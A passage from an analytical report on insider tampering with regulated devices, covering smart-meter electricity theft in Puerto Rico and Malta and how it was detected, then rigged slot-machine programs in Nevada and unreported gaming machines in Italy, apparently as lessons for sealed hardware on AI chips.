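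PREPA had billed $14 million for stolen electricity by 31 October 2009, and it expected its theft programme to bring in an extra $50 million a year from fiscal year 2011. It also planned to refer the cases from the two inspection operations for criminal prosecution. No prosecution for reprogramming meters in Puerto Rico seems to have become public, and Krebs names no suspects. The insiders may have been dismissed, settled quietly or faced no penalty.

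### Tougher meters and later losses

URS reported in 2013 that PREPA's early remotely read meters had resisted tampering poorly. The utility worked with vendors on sturdier models and improved the seals on meters still in its warehouses. By 2013 it was buying meters with the most robust protection on the market and enough memory to store many months of readings.

Stronger cases and seals do not stop someone who uses the service interface. The stored readings are more useful, because a household whose consumption falls by half from one week to the next is easy to spot. PREPA therefore compared customers' current use with their past use. This comparison fails if somebody altered the meter years ago or before the customer moved in, because the past readings are false too. PREPA also made unannounced inspections, ran a telephone line for anonymous tips, and compared the electricity flowing through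 a power line with the total recorded by the meters of the customers it supplied, a method that was important in Malta.

Starting in fiscal year 2011, PREPA installed meters that can disconnect a customer remotely and reconnect the supply within minutes of a payment, so they act as interlocks as well as recorders. About 170,000 were in place by June 2013, equivalent to roughly 12% of PREPA's customers. URS reports that the meters made disconnection and reconnection much faster for short-term customers and in problematic locations. It does not present the 170,000 as a count of fraudulent meters replaced.

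In budget slides, PREPA still reported a line loss of 3,623 million kWh for fiscal year 2014, or 17% of output. This figure includes the utility's own consumption, so it is not comparable with the 14.9% from 2009. Theft, unbilled supply and meter problems accounted for about a third of the loss, or about 5.7% of output. If 8% really was stolen in 2010, theft had fallen by more than a quarter. But the two figures come from different sources, and PREPA rounded its share to the nearest third. Even if the fall was real, the inspections, fines and new meters came within a few years of each other, and the totals don't show how much each contributed.

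### Did the fraud spread?

The FBI predicted with "medium confidence" that this type of fraud would spread across the United States along with smart meters, because altering the meters was easy and profitable. Two years later, neither Krebs nor Greentech Media named a second American utility with the same problem.

Greentech Media argued that hacking a meter would not be worthwhile for many customers on the mainland, and that smart meters would greatly reduce theft at most utilities. The Canadian utility BC Hydro gave recovering stolen electricity as a main economic reason for installing them. The argument about cost is only partly convincing. At half the Puerto Rican electricity price, a household that uses 800 kWh a month would save $42 to $63 a month and recover the cost of the alteration in 5 to 24 months, while utilities expected their meters to last 20 to 30 years. A better reason to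 expect less fraud on the mainland may be that customers there would have had to find a corrupt insider or someone trained by one.

The lack of further cases is only weak evidence that the forecast was wrong. A reprogrammed meter looks normal, and a utility that discovers one has little reason to announce it. Robert Former, a security engineer at the meter manufacturer Itron, told KrebsOnSecurity that the first reaction of organisations of any size is to cover such incidents up. The FBI's bulletin became public only because somebody gave it to a journalist. Insiders later sold altered smart meters in Malta, and the case ended in prosecutions.

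## Bribed meter installers in Malta and detection by energy balance

In February 2014, Malta's energy minister announced that employees of Enemalta, the state electricity company, had been fitting smart meters that recorded less electricity than the customer used. Several of these employees went to prison, whereas no prosecution of the insiders in Puerto Rico seems to have become public. Malta's auditors also published yearly figures for electricity lost before, during and after the fraud.

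Enemalta was replacing every meter on the islands, so the insiders did not have to return to meters already in service. Middlemen approached customers during the switchover and offered to put them in touch with an installer, according to MaltaToday's *Meter tampering go-between handed tough sentence*. MaltaToday's *Enemalta customers paid up to €5,200 for tampered smart meters* reports that customers testified to paying between €1,200 and €5,200 for a low-reading meter. One employee, convicted over ten meters, forfeited €3,000 as his profit, or €300 a meter. If that was typical, the middlemen kept most of what customers paid.

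The alteration was hard to see. In MaltaToday's *Enemalta employees suspended over 1,000 tampered smart meters*, Enemalta officials say that even their own staff could not force the meters open without breaking them. Enemalta sent some suspicious meters to Enel, the Italian supplier, which at first found nothing wrong. Only further tests uncovered the tampering, so an inspector at the customer's door would have had little chance of noticing it.

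### The warning in 2012

Enemalta had been warned almost two years earlier, in April 2012, when a Labour Party news site claimed that tampered meters were cutting some bills by 75%. Malta's National Audit Office took up the question in its *ARMS Ltd. Follow-up to the 2011 Auditor General Report* (2012). Enemalta told the auditors that reports of meters with built-in reduced rates were untrue and that the technology made such meters impossible. It added that the system compared the electricity billed with the electricity generated and would automatically raise an alarm if they differed.

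The auditors did not check these claims. They had no specialist and thought hiring one would cost too much, partly because the stories of theft might be exaggerated. They said they were "reasonably assured", on condition that the utility kept looking for fraud. But their own report gave reasons for doubt. Only 68,814 electricity meters were connected to the central system in May 2012, so it did not receive most of the readings needed for an automatic comparison. ARMS, the company that issued the bills, had not set up a unit to detect meter fraud and saw no need to analyse its customers' data statistically.

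MaltaToday's *Smart meters’ safety features ‘inexistent’, Grima denies misleading NAO* later reported the allegation that the safeguards described to the auditors did not exist. The official concerned denied misleading anyone, and his lawyer said a reorganisation had moved the work away from him after June 2012.

### How the fraud came to light

Enemalta said its theft control unit had found the fraud by analysing consumption patterns. MaltaToday's *1,000 tampered meters?* gives more weight to a series of anonymous letters, which described the brokers and identified the employees involved. The police learned how the installers altered the meters only when they questioned one of them. Both accounts could be true, since a letter can name an installer and the billing data can then show which of his customers' consumption fell. But Enemalta's chief executive said theft took three to six months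 to detect, and this racket had been running for about two years.

The minister put the number of tampered meters at 1,000 out of around 200,000 installed, or 0.5%, but this was never a confirmed count. The Malta Independent's *Government busts smart meter tampering racket* (2014) describes 1,000 as the number of meters tested, and Enemalta could not tell MaltaToday how many it had physically found altered. One technician admitted to tampering with around 250, according to The Malta Independent (2014). The minister later told parliament that 428 customers had come forward to settle, according to MaltaToday's *428 consumers apply for energy theft amnesty*, which gives a firmer minimum of about 0.2% of installed meters. The true share was probably higher, because customers who thought they were safe had no reason to come forward.

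### Prison for installers, a settlement for customers

The technician with 250 meters and the employee with ten each received two years in prison. According to MaltaToday's *Second Enemalta employee jailed over bribery*, the magistrate explained that it made no difference that the employee had only ten meters, because such conduct could destroy trust in the public service. Camilleri (2015) reports in *Former Enemalta technician jailed for thirty months for installing rigged smart meters* that a third technician, who changed his initial plea of not guilty, received 30 months in prison and a €10,000 fine.

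Customers were treated much more gently. They had six weeks to come forward, pay for the unbilled electricity with interest, and pay a 10% penalty. In return they avoided prosecution, according to MaltaToday's *No criminal steps against consumers who report irregularity voluntarily*. The government wanted evidence against the employees, and it got some when customers who had bought the meters testified against the middlemen. Enemalta had already offered a period of grace in 2006, which 2,408 customers used, according to The Malta Independent (2006). The drawback of a second amnesty is that customers may reasonably wait for a third.

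The 10% penalty was also the normal one at the time, and it was far too low to deter anyone by itself. Someone who steals electricity worth €1,000 and is caught pays back €1,100. Leaving out interest, the bribe and the risk of prosecution, theft pays unless:

chance of being caught × €1,100 > €1,000

The chance of being caught must therefore exceed 91% to deter the theft. In 2014 the government raised the penalty to as much as 200% of the value stolen. At that level the same thief pays back €3,000, so the chance need only exceed one in three.

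Prosecuting the customers who had not settled proved harder. Fourteen faced charges of stealing €93,000 of electricity between them. One admitted it and received a suspended sentence, while the other 13 pleaded not guilty, according to MaltaToday's *Fourteen Enemalta clients charged with stealing €93,000 in electricity*. An appeal court later overturned the conviction of Enemalta's former head of accounts, who had a tampered meter at home, ruling it unsafe. MaltaToday's *Two acquitted over meter tampering* reports that a court-appointed expert found one of the meters was faulty and had not been tampered with.

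### Comparing a street's supply with its meters

The comparison that Enemalta described to the auditors is called an energy balance. The method is sound, but a total for a whole country gives very little information. Malta was already losing about 7.5% of its supply to theft and billing errors in 2011, before the racket became widespread, so an alarm for any discrepancy would have rung continuously without showing where to look.

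The method becomes much more useful at the level of a street. A local transformer supplies a few dozen homes, and the utility can put its own meter on the transformer. It then takes four steps:

1. Read how much energy the transformer supplied over a period.
2. Add up what the customers' meters reported for the same period.
3. Subtract that sum, and the energy the cables are expected to lose as heat, from the transformer's reading.
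4. Investigate if the remainder is too large to be a measurement error.

Suppose a transformer supplies 50 homes that together use 20,000 kWh in a month, and the cables lose another 600 kWh. Two of the homes have altered meters. Each of these homes uses 800 kWh but its meter records only 200, so 1,200 kWh goes unrecorded.

| | kWh in the month |
| --- | --- |
| Supplied by the transformer | 20,600 |
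| Reported by the 50 meters | 18,800 |
| Expected line losses | 600 |
| Unexplained | 1,200 |

The result is the same however the thief takes the electricity. If all 50 meters are accurate but one customer draws 1,200 kWh through a wire around the meter, the transformer still supplies 20,600 kWh, the meters still record 18,800, and the same 1,200 is missing. A seal cannot reveal this kind of bypass, because the meter behind it is intact. MaltaToday's *Former Enemalta engineer gets suspended sentence for tampering with meters* describes such a case in Malta, in which an engineer helped businesses in the south of the island bypass their meters.

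The energy balance shows the utility in the example that 1,200 kWh is missing, but not which of the 50 homes is taking it. Detailed readings can narrow the search. If a meter always records a quarter of the true consumption, the unrecorded energy is three times the recorded amount, so the missing energy will rise and fall with that home's readings. A bypassed circuit may leave no such pattern, because none of its current passes through a customer meter. The utility may then have to measure along the cable or inspect the homes one by one.

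An energy balance can't reliably detect thefts that are no larger than its errors. If the utility estimates that the cables lose 600 kWh a month and they really lose 800, it will see 200 kWh of apparent theft, which it can't distinguish from a customer hiding 200 kWh. Poor records are a worse problem, because if the utility lists a 400 kWh home under the wrong transformer, one street appears to be stealing 400 kWh and another appears to report more than it received. Missing readings also make the total wrong. At the end of 2014 Enemalta could get a reading at least every 20 days from only 61% of its accounts, according to the National Audit Office's *Smart and RF meters’ contribution to more accurate and timely utilities billing* (2021). Enemalta therefore could not have balanced many streets without sending someone to read the remaining meters.

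Malaysia has been installing meters on its distribution transformers as well as smart meters for customers. In Bernama's *DTM And Smart Meters Help Uncover More Electricity Theft* (2026), the deputy prime minister, Fadillah Yusof, says that recorded cases of electricity theft have risen since 2021 because the authorities can now detect them. The Star's *More than 5,000 electricity theft cases detected through Smart Meters* (2026) gives the total up to 2025. Fadillah's explanation is plausible, but a count of detected cases doesn't measure how much theft remains or whether it has fallen.

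The Malaysian cases also show that finding the building where power is being stolen may not identify the thief. Some tenants stole power to mine cryptocurrency while the electricity account was still in the landlord's name, and some account holders were left owing hundreds of thousands. Fadillah said the government was looking for ways to help those who were truly innocent, and advised landlords to transfer the accounts to their tenants.

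It can also be hard to prove how much electricity was stolen. In a case reported in Illum's *Serq tad-dawl f'pastizzeria f'Ħal Luqa jwassal għal sentenza sospiża* ("Electricity theft at a pastry shop in Luqa leads to a suspended sentence"), a Maltese court convicted the defendant but held that prosecutors had not proved how much he stole or for how long. Stored energy balances for the street could help by showing when the gap between supplied and metered electricity opened and how large it was.

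### Why most flagged meters are innocent

A utility without transformer meters can search its billing data instead. A program compares each customer's readings with that customer's past readings and with those of similar customers, and flags any that look too low. In Malta, the old meter's readings provided a baseline, so a bill that halved at the switchover was worth checking. But consumption can also fall for innocent reasons, such as a child leaving home or a shop losing trade.

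Such innocent explanations matter because honest customers greatly outnumber thieves. Take a hypothetical utility with one million meters, 1% of them tampered. Its program flags 90% of the tampered meters and wrongly flags 5% of the honest ones:

- Tampered meters flagged: 10,000 × 0.90 = 9,000
- Honest meters flagged: 990,000 × 0.05 = 49,500
- Share of flagged meters that are tampered: 9,000 ÷ 58,500 = 15%

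More than five in six visits would therefore be to honest customers, even though the program sounds accurate. That share rises when tampering is rarer. On the minister's figures for Malta, 1,000 tampered meters out of 200,000, the same program would flag 10,850 meters, and only 8% of those would be tampered. Enemalta (2016) reports 1,514 inspections in 2015. At that pace it would need seven years to visit every flagged meter.

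Yet the minister said that 95% of the tests on suspicious meters had confirmed tampering. A program that screened all 200,000 meters and caught 900 of the 1,000 tampered ones could reach that rate only if it wrongly flagged no more than about 47 of the 199,000 honest customers, or one in 4,200. It is hard to believe that a program that looks for low bills could be so accurate. The 95% is much more plausible if Enemalta already had the names of the installers and tested the meters they had fitted. It therefore probably reflects the quality of the tip-offs, which makes it weak evidence of how well pattern analysis works and no evidence of how common tampering was.

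Enemalta's ordinary inspections had a lower hit rate, though the exact figure is unclear. The company carried out about 2,300 inspections in 2014 and 2015 and stopped over 760 thefts. If every case came from an inspection, the hit rate was one in three. That seems too high for premises chosen at random, which is how Enemalta says it chose them. Either the inspectors followed suspicions, or Enemalta learned of many of the cases in other ways. In Puerto Rico, by comparison, door-to-door visits in wealthy developments found irregularities in about 6% of homes.

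Developers of detection programs often lack enough confirmed cases to test them on. They can create artificial cases by altering honest customers' readings, for example by halving them. If a program finds 90% of these, that result applies only to the kind of cut its developer chose. The program may do much worse against an installer who knows which patterns it flags and lowers the readings gradually. Only visits to flagged customers, and to some unflagged ones, can show how well it detects real theft.

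Combining the two methods helps a great deal. The balance has already shown that something is wrong in the street with 50 homes. If the program is then applied only to those homes, it will on average flag 1.8 of the two tampered meters and 2.4 of the 48 untampered ones, so 43% of the flagged meters are tampered. An inspector could visit the four or so flagged homes in a morning. The program is no more accurate than before, but more of its flags are correct because theft is more common among these homes.

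### Losses before and after the new meters

Malta's auditors published a figure for each year from 2009 to 2019 for apparent losses, meaning electricity that customers used but did not pay for because of theft or billing errors. Enemalta's own figures differ:

| Year | Apparent losses, National Audit Office | Losses reported by Enemalta |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2009 | 7.64% | |
| 2011 | 7.49% | |
| 2012 | 9.25% | 6.7% |
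| 2013 | 8.76% | 6% |
| 2014 | 5.20% | |
| 2015 | 2.47% | 2.85% |
| 2016 | 0.78% | |
| 2019 | 1.42% | |

Losses clearly fell from 2013 to 2015, by almost three quarters on the auditors' figures and by about half on Enemalta's. The two sets of figures differ by up to 2.8 percentage points, and neither source explains why. That is a large difference when estimating how much one racket contributed.

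The timing makes it hard to credit the meters alone for the fall in losses. By May 2012 the installers had fitted 79% of the electricity meters due by then, but losses peaked that year. They fell slightly in 2013 and began to fall steeply only in 2014, the year of the arrests.

Removing the altered meters can't explain most of the eight-percentage-point fall in losses between 2013 and 2016 either. The Malta Independent (2014) reports that Enemalta expected to recover €10 million from the 400 or so customers who settled. The auditors' figures imply an average price of about 18 cents per kWh in 2013. If the theft lasted two years, and we subtract the 10% penalty and ignore interest, these customers stole about 25 million kWh a year, or 1.2% of supply. If all 1,000 suspected meters hid as much on average, the total was about 3% of supply. That is roughly in line with the 1.8-point rise in losses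 between 2011 and 2012, when the racket is supposed to have grown sharply.

So most of the improvement must have had other causes, and several are possible. Enemalta nearly doubled its inspections between 2014 and 2015, hired more inspectors and began monitoring consumption patterns continuously. The penalty rose from 10% to as much as 200%. The share of electricity bills based on actual consumption also rose, from 53% in 2010 to 92% in 2020, and better billing lowers apparent losses even if nobody stops stealing. Finally, going by the auditors' figures, the average price of electricity fell from 18 cents to about 13 cents between 2013 and 2016, which made theft worth roughly a quarter less.

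The smart meters made some of these measures possible, particularly the monitoring and the better bills, but remote reading was not enough on its own. The same project connected most of Malta's water meters, and apparent water losses stayed at around 30% of supply throughout. The comparison is imperfect, because water meters miss the slow trickle that refills a roof tank, and more data cannot correct for water that a meter never registered.

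The auditors valued the reduction in electricity losses at around €45 million over the period, and Enemalta recovered a further €12.6 million from thieves and customers with unregistered consumption. Enemalta's share of the investment was €85 million. A later chief executive said theft had fallen to negligible levels, according to MaltaToday's *Enemalta electricity theft brought down to negligible levels, CEO says*. That fits the auditors' figure for 2016, but unbilled electricity then rose every year, from 18 million kWh to 37 million kWh by 2019.

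## Slot-machine controllers in Nevada

Unlike an electric utility, which loses money when its meters read low, a casino gains when its slot machines underpay. The casino also holds the machines, and a player who misses a jackpot can't tell an altered program from bad luck. Nevada had 149,367 slot machines in mid-2025, and its casinos won $10.6 billion from slot players over the preceding year, according to the Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Information Sheet FY25* (2025). The Board inspects machines and investigates cheating, while the separate Nevada Gaming Commission decides on licences and penalties.

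Each machine runs a control program that draws random numbers, turns them into cards or symbols, determines whether the player has won, and keeps the accounts. The program sets the hold, which is the share of all money bet that the machine keeps in the long run. With a hold of 5%, players get back $95 of every $100 they bet, on average. Anyone who can change the program can change the hold or block particular prizes.

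### Who cheats whom

Many slot cheats are players who take money from the casino. The New Jersey Division of Gaming Enforcement's *Division of Gaming Enforcement Files Petition to Place Two Slot Cheats* describes two men convicted of swindling more than $6 million from Las Vegas casinos in 1996 and 1997. Players don't always have to tamper with the machine. Reason's *Bug in Video Poker Machine Leads to Federal Hacking Case* describes a 2009 investigation into a fault in a widely used poker machine, which the state's approval process had evidently missed. In these cases the casino is the victim, so it has a strong reason to help the inspectors.

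Only cheating by insiders and operators is relevant to a sealed device for an AI chip. Insiders have trusted access to the machines or to the tools that check them, and may work for the operator, the manufacturer or the regulator. Operators can cheat players by withholding prizes, or cheat the state by hiding taxable winnings. General statistics on slot cheating would be misleading here because they can consist largely of cases where casinos caught players.

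### From approval to the casino floor

Under the Nevada Gaming Commission's *Regulation 14* (2023), a manufacturer must apply for approval of each new machine. The Gaming Control Board evaluates the machine, and a field test in a casino may follow. The manufacturer must certify the product before final approval. A later change to the control program counts as a modification and needs its own approval. People who write these programs need a licence, unless they work under contract for a licensed manufacturer. The state keeps a list of approved devices and can order a casino to remove a machine that loses its approval.

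Private laboratories registered by the Commission do some of the testing. Manufacturers presumably pay them, which would create the same conflict of interest as hauliers paying tachograph workshops, although the Board also has its own laboratory. Reviewers also face pressure to work quickly. The Board reviews about 2,000 new and modified products a year, and the Las Vegas Review-Journal (2024) reported a new requirement to evaluate a slot machine modification within one day of the application. The Nevada Independent reported that manufacturers had been pushing for faster approvals.

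The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Technical Standards for Gaming Devices and On-Line Slot Systems* (2005) describes several ways to prevent machines in use from running a different program from the approved one. The document is a draft revision, so its wording may differ from the rules now in force.

Slot machines traditionally store their program on a chip that the machine can't alter. Somebody can still replace the chip, so the machine must also check its own program, and the check must detect 99.99% of possible storage failures. A 16-bit checksum, a short number calculated from the program, would be enough, because a random error has only a 1 in 65,536 chance of leaving it unchanged. But this is a test for faulty chips, and someone who deliberately alters the program can design the change to pass it.

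The draft is much stricter about programs in storage that the machine can alter. The machine must verify that every component is an authentic copy of the approved one, with an error rate below 1 in 10³⁸, and must refuse to run if any component is wrong. The verification program must be in storage that the machine can't alter, because otherwise a cheat could change both the program and the check. The machine must also record the date, reason and component for each software change.

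For games controlled from a central server, the draft adds a check in which an inspector enters a number and the system uses it to calculate a result from the installed programs. Because the result depends on the number, a tampered system can't just repeat a correct answer stored earlier. Full administrative access to the server requires two people, and a second computer keeps a copy of the log where the person making a change can't reach it. These rules at least address insiders, because one corrupt administrator couldn't get full access alone or erase the evidence.

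The physical protection is weaker. A machine must resist forced entry and have a cover over its circuit boards, but it has to keep evidence of an entry only until somebody properly clears it or starts a new game. That may alert staff to a player who has forced the door, but it offers little protection against the operator, who may fit the lock and whose employees can clear the warning. The Illinois Gaming Board's evidence tape protects better against a dishonest operator, because the operator's staff can't remove it without a state agent.

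Monitoring systems collect each machine's record of bets and payouts. In Illinois the regulator must have access to the system, whereas Nevada's definition covers equipment that gathers the data within a casino. An operator might disconnect a machine, as some did from a state network in Italy. Under the Nevada draft, a terminal that depends on a server must become unplayable if it loses the connection, so the link acts as an interlock. However, the server is in the casino, so the connection alone doesn't give the state any data.

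Finally, casinos can compare each machine's actual hold with its designed hold. The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Associated Equipment Review Checklist* includes an item on whether a slot system can produce this comparison for individual machines in private gaming rooms, with a figure that covers at least two years. Like an energy balance, the comparison can reveal a false result without anyone opening the device.

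### American Coin

American Coin was one of Nevada's largest slot route operators, which place machines in bars and other businesses and collect or share the winnings. In 1989 its former programmer, Larry Volk, admitted to Board agents that he had written programs that withheld some jackpots when players bet the maximum. He said that two of American Coin's three partners had ordered it and that he had feared losing his job. Burbank's *License To Steal* reports that at least 500 of the company's 1,106 machines contained the programs.

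The Board estimated that American Coin kept $10 million to $20 million in jackpots between 1986 and 1989. If 500 machines were altered, that is $20,000 to $40,000 per machine. The scheme went undetected for more than three years.

The company could alter and even build its own machines, so it did not have to corrupt an outside technician. The licence its partners applied for in 1983 covered manufacturing and distributing machines as well as operating them. The regulators had seen warning signs, such as poor bookkeeping and owners who paid themselves in cash from the machines before banking the rest. In response, they required the company to pay salaries by cheque, and they approved the licence after a hearing of a couple of minutes.

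It is unclear what first led agents to Volk, but the case depended heavily on him because prosecutors could use the altered machines to prove that somebody had cheated, but needed a witness to prove who had ordered it. They had prepared a case that could have led to hundreds of felony charges, one for each altered machine. In October 1990 a hired gunman shot Volk dead outside his home. Prosecutors decided that his videotaped testimony would not persuade a jury, and dropped the cheating charges.

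The Commission had already revoked the partners' licences in 1989, and the company closed and filed for bankruptcy. The partners paid $1 million in fines, two of them $362,500 each and the third $275,000, according to the Las Vegas Sun. The third partner later tried to recover his licence and his money. He argued that the Board had withheld a memo in which Volk cleared him. The Board's lawyer said Volk had testified only that he didn't know whether this partner knew about the cheating.

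A simple statistical check might have exposed the scheme much earlier. Suppose a machine pays a top prize of 800 times the bet once in every 40,000 games. That prize accounts for 800 ÷ 40,000, or 2%, of the money bet. A machine played 1,000 times a day will pay it about once every 40 days, so two months without that prize is not suspicious.

But 500 such machines play 15 million games in 30 days and should pay about 375 top prizes. If the program blocks half of those prizes, the total falls to about 188. Chance would rarely move the total by more than 60, so one month's figures would be enough to detect the blocking if somebody combined them and the operator had not falsified them.

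Nevada may not have had those figures. Bars with 15 or fewer machines now pay the state a flat fee per machine instead of a percentage of winnings, so the state can tax a machine without knowing its winnings. American Coin averaged about 12 machines per location, based on Burbank's count of 93 locations (the Sun gives 60). If similar tax rules applied in the 1980s, the altered machines were in the places where the state had the least reason to collect data.

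After the case, the Board ordered tests for cheating devices on all 145,000 machines in the state. The Commission had adopted Regulation 14 in July 1989, and the technical standards date from September. Volk confessed around the start of September, so work on the new rules probably began before then, and they may not have been a response to the case.

In 1989 Nevada's Commission ordered the manufacturer Universal to alter machines already in service that had a misleading "near-miss" feature, and gave it until the end of the year to do so, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Misleading Slot Machines Retrofitted, Nevada Says*. Casinos could legally keep using each machine until it was altered. However, the order addressed a manufacturer's design rather than operators' secret changes to an approved one.

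### The inspectors' own laptops

Ronald Harris was an electronics expert at the Nevada Gaming Control Board, whose agents connected laptops to slot machines to check them for tampering. Harris secretly added a cheating program to the laptop software. During an inspection, the program installed itself on the machine without the agent's knowledge, and the machine would then pay a jackpot after a particular sequence of bets. His accomplices played these machines and collected the jackpots.

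State agents' seals would not have prevented this, because the person who brought in the altered software was entitled to open the machine. Comparing the installed program with the approved copy helps only if the insider doesn't control the tool used for the comparison. A second checking tool, written and kept by different people, would have been more likely to detect the change.

Harris later found a way to predict the results of some electronic games without tampering with them. In December 1994 he and an accomplice won $10,000 from a Las Vegas keno machine in less than five minutes. They then tried the method in Atlantic City, where the accomplice won a $100,000 keno prize at Bally's Park Place. Police arrested the accomplice at the casino before it paid him, and arrested Harris when he landed in Las Vegas. The New Jersey Division of Gaming Enforcement's *Reid E. McNeal* dates the charges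 against both men to 15 January 1995.

A suspiciously large win in another state exposed Harris, not an inspection of a Nevada slot machine. The slot rigging took longer to establish. The Board sent prosecutors a detailed explanation of it in October 1995, and Nevada authorities arrested Harris for it that December, according to the Las Vegas Sun's chronology.

In January 1998 a judge sentenced Harris to seven years in prison. The Las Vegas Sun reported that prosecutors had traced at least $42,000 in illegal jackpots through tax forms but said nobody knew the true total. Harris's lawyer said he had made only $15,000. The judge put more weight on the betrayal of public trust than on the amount, much as the Maltese magistrate did with the meter installers. The partners in American Coin never stood trial for cheating, although their company had kept hundreds of times as much as Harris.

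The casinos held the machines and lost the money, so Harris was not acting for them. His case is still relevant because a dishonest operator could have paid someone in his position to approve altered machines or alter them during a check. Harris accused others at the Board of misconduct, but the attorney general's office investigated and found the allegations unsubstantiated.

There seems to be no available account of what the Board did afterwards to protect its laptops. It amended its technical standards on physical security and control programs in November 1997, between Harris's guilty plea and his sentence, but the standards contain no explanation for the change. The two-person rule in the 2005 draft would make a similar scheme harder on a casino's game server, but it does not cover the tools that inspectors bring with them.

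The television network ABC obtained tapes of Harris's interviews and used them to argue that slot machines are easy to rig against players. The president of the American Gaming Association, the casino industry's trade body, responded that nothing gaming companies did changed a customer's odds of winning. Most companies may well have been honest, but American Coin had changed players' odds for more than three years.

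### Every location inspected, no published rate

The Nevada Gaming Control Board's *Informational Report* (2026) says the Board's technology staff inspect every licensed location at least once every three years. They check whether machines comply with the rules and look for products that are no longer approved. If they examine every machine at each location, they inspect about 50,000 machines a year.

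The report lists only 15 engineers, auditors and technicians for this work, so each would have to inspect about 3,300 machines a year on top of reviewing new products. The Board's statistics for the previous year show 44 authorised professional positions in the same division, which would reduce the load to about 1,100 each. The difference may be due to vacancies or to staff the report leaves out. At either staffing level, an inspector probably can't spend long on each machine, and an operator who alters one just after an inspection could have nearly three years before the next.

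The inspections would still give an unusually good estimate of how common tampering is. Because inspectors eventually visit everyone, the share of machines that failed would be free of the selection bias in the tachograph figures. But the Board's report doesn't count violations, and a search found no rate of tampering by operators elsewhere, though the state's budget documents may contain some figures. The search also found no results from the tests of 145,000 machines after the American Coin case, which could have given the best estimate.

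In the late 1980s, at least about 0.3% of the 145,000 machines in Nevada had been altered, counting only American Coin's 500. There is no comparable minimum for today.

Individual cases add little to this. Banning recounts that in 1952 inspectors found two machines altered to block jackpots at a hotel in Carlin, Nevada, three months after its owner got his licence. Time reported that Nevada closed two casinos within a month for rigged dice games, one of them after a tip about heavy losses. The Board also pursues small matters. *Poor recordkeeping results in fine for slot machine distributor* (Ryan, 2010) describes a $2,500 penalty for a company that had no record of the serial numbers of slot machines it sold, including five that went to one business. A regulator that fines companies over serial numbers probably wouldn't ignore tampering it knew about, but we can't tell from so few known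 cases how much it misses.

### What a licence has to be worth

A common explanation for why operators comply is that a gaming licence is worth more than they could earn by tampering. The American Coin figures give a rough idea of what this requires. The fine was only 5 to 10% of the jackpots withheld, so it could not have deterred the company even if detection had been certain. The threat of losing the licence had to do nearly all the work. Leaving out prison, and assuming that the company keeps what it took, tampering stops paying when:

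chance of being caught × (fine + value of licence) > gain

The value of the licence here means the future profit from honest operation. With a fine of $1 million, the licence has to be worth more than:

| Chance of being caught over the whole scheme | If the gain is $10 million | If the gain is $20 million |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100% | $9 million | $19 million |
| 50% | $19 million | $39 million |
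| 25% | $39 million | $79 million |
| 10% | $99 million | $199 million |

At a 25% chance and the lower gain, American Coin's licence would have needed to be worth about $35,000 for each of its 1,106 machines to deter cheating. Perhaps it was worth that much and the partners misjudged the risk, or perhaps they judged it correctly and expected not to be caught. The case doesn't show which, but a valuable licence was not enough to keep this large operator honest.

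The explanation is more convincing for big casinos. A slot machine in Nevada's larger venues now wins about $82,000 a year on average, before taxes and other costs. The 305 largest licensees earn 36.5% of their revenue from gaming, but many of their hotel and restaurant customers presumably come for the casino, so losing the licence would hurt the rest of the business too. Cheating on tax would save little by comparison. At the top rate of 6.75%, a casino that hid $1 million of winnings would save $67,500. A bar that has a few machines and earns steadily from drinks has much less to lose.

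Casinos can also legally keep more of the players' money by choosing approved games with a higher hold, within limits set by the state, whereas a haulier who wants a driver to drive for 15 hours has to break the law. If casinos rarely tamper, this legal option could be as important a reason as the value of the licence. An AI developer that wanted more computing than an interlock allowed would not have a similar option.

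A large licensee might also doubt that the state would close it. The 305 largest licensees employ 146,675 people, an average of about 480 each, and gaming taxes bring Nevada around $1.2 billion a year. Regulators can fine a company or impose conditions instead, and an operator that expects this will consider only the fine, not the risk of closure.

Licensing does have one clear advantage over criminal law, which is that its standard for imposing penalties is much easier to meet than a jury's. A disciplinary complaint by the Nevada Gaming Control Board describes the Commission's power to revoke a licence or impose a fine "for any cause deemed reasonable". Prosecutors could not try the American Coin partners for cheating without their witness, but the Commission had already put the company out of business.

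## Networked gaming machines in Italy

Most of Italy's slot machines are in ordinary bars, cafés and arcades. PressGiochi's *AWP e VLT, il Mef certifica il calo del settore* (2026), a trade-press summary of a finance ministry report to parliament, gives figures of 220,000 to 230,000 AWP (amusement with prizes) machines and about 55,000 video lottery terminals, which are in dedicated gaming halls. Nevada has fewer machines, and the threat of losing a licence deters its large casinos more than it would deter Italian bars. Since 2004 Italy has instead relied on a network meant to collect data from each machine, but most machines did not report to it in its first years.

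### From the game board to the tax office

The tax is a percentage of the money customers play, so the state needs a correct count from every machine. An AWP consists of a cabinet and a game board, which certifying bodies test as a unit before the state approves the model, according to Ztudenti's *Giochi e Scommesse*, a set of student notes on gambling law. The board sends its data through an access point to a private company that holds a state concession to run part of the network. Sogei, the state's information technology company, keeps the central database.

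Italy had 13 concession holders in 2004 and has 10 now. According to the legal website Foroeuropeo, Italy's highest court ruled in 2019 that a concession holder is a public accounting agent, because the money played belongs to the public and the company must account for it. But concession holders presumably need the firms that own the machines as customers, which gives them a conflict of interest something like that of a workshop that seals tachographs for hauliers.

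Customers played €14.9 billion on AWPs in 2025, and the state took €3.6 billion of it in tax. The tax comes to about €16,000 per machine, which gives an idea of what an operator can gain from a false count.

### Two and a half years without data

For two and a half years, 136,000 of the 207,000 gaming machines in Italy went on taking money without communicating with the state, according to the news site Blitz Quotidiano. The contracts set penalties for this, but the regulator (the state monopolies administration, now part of the customs agency) did not apply them at the time.

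A government inquiry led by Alfiero Grandi, a junior minister, reported on the network in March 2007. Parliament's anti-mafia committee, the Commissione antimafia, later summarised its findings. The regulator had recorded €15.4 billion of play in 2006, but the tax police (the Guardia di Finanza) estimated the true total at €43.5 billion. If the estimate was right, the official count missed nearly two thirds of the money. Several operators broadly agreed with the estimate, but nobody had measured the true total. The inquiry also thought that about 200,000 machines were running without a connection, more than the 136,000, perhaps because it included machines that the state had never authorised.

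Operators had declared about 40,000 machines to be in storage, which officially explained why they reported no play. The inquiry pointed out that these machines could easily have been in use. One concession holder had reportedly registered about 27,000 machines at a single bar in Sicily, all on the same date. A simple check on the number of machines per address would have caught that entry, but the network could not, because neither a machine in a warehouse nor an unconnected machine in a bar sends data to the central system.

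### From €98 billion to €349 million

Prosecutors at the Court of Auditors, which tries cases about damage to public money, originally sought €98 billion from the ten concession holders, according to Gaming Intelligence, though Blitz Quotidiano's account of the 136,000 machines gives €58 billion.

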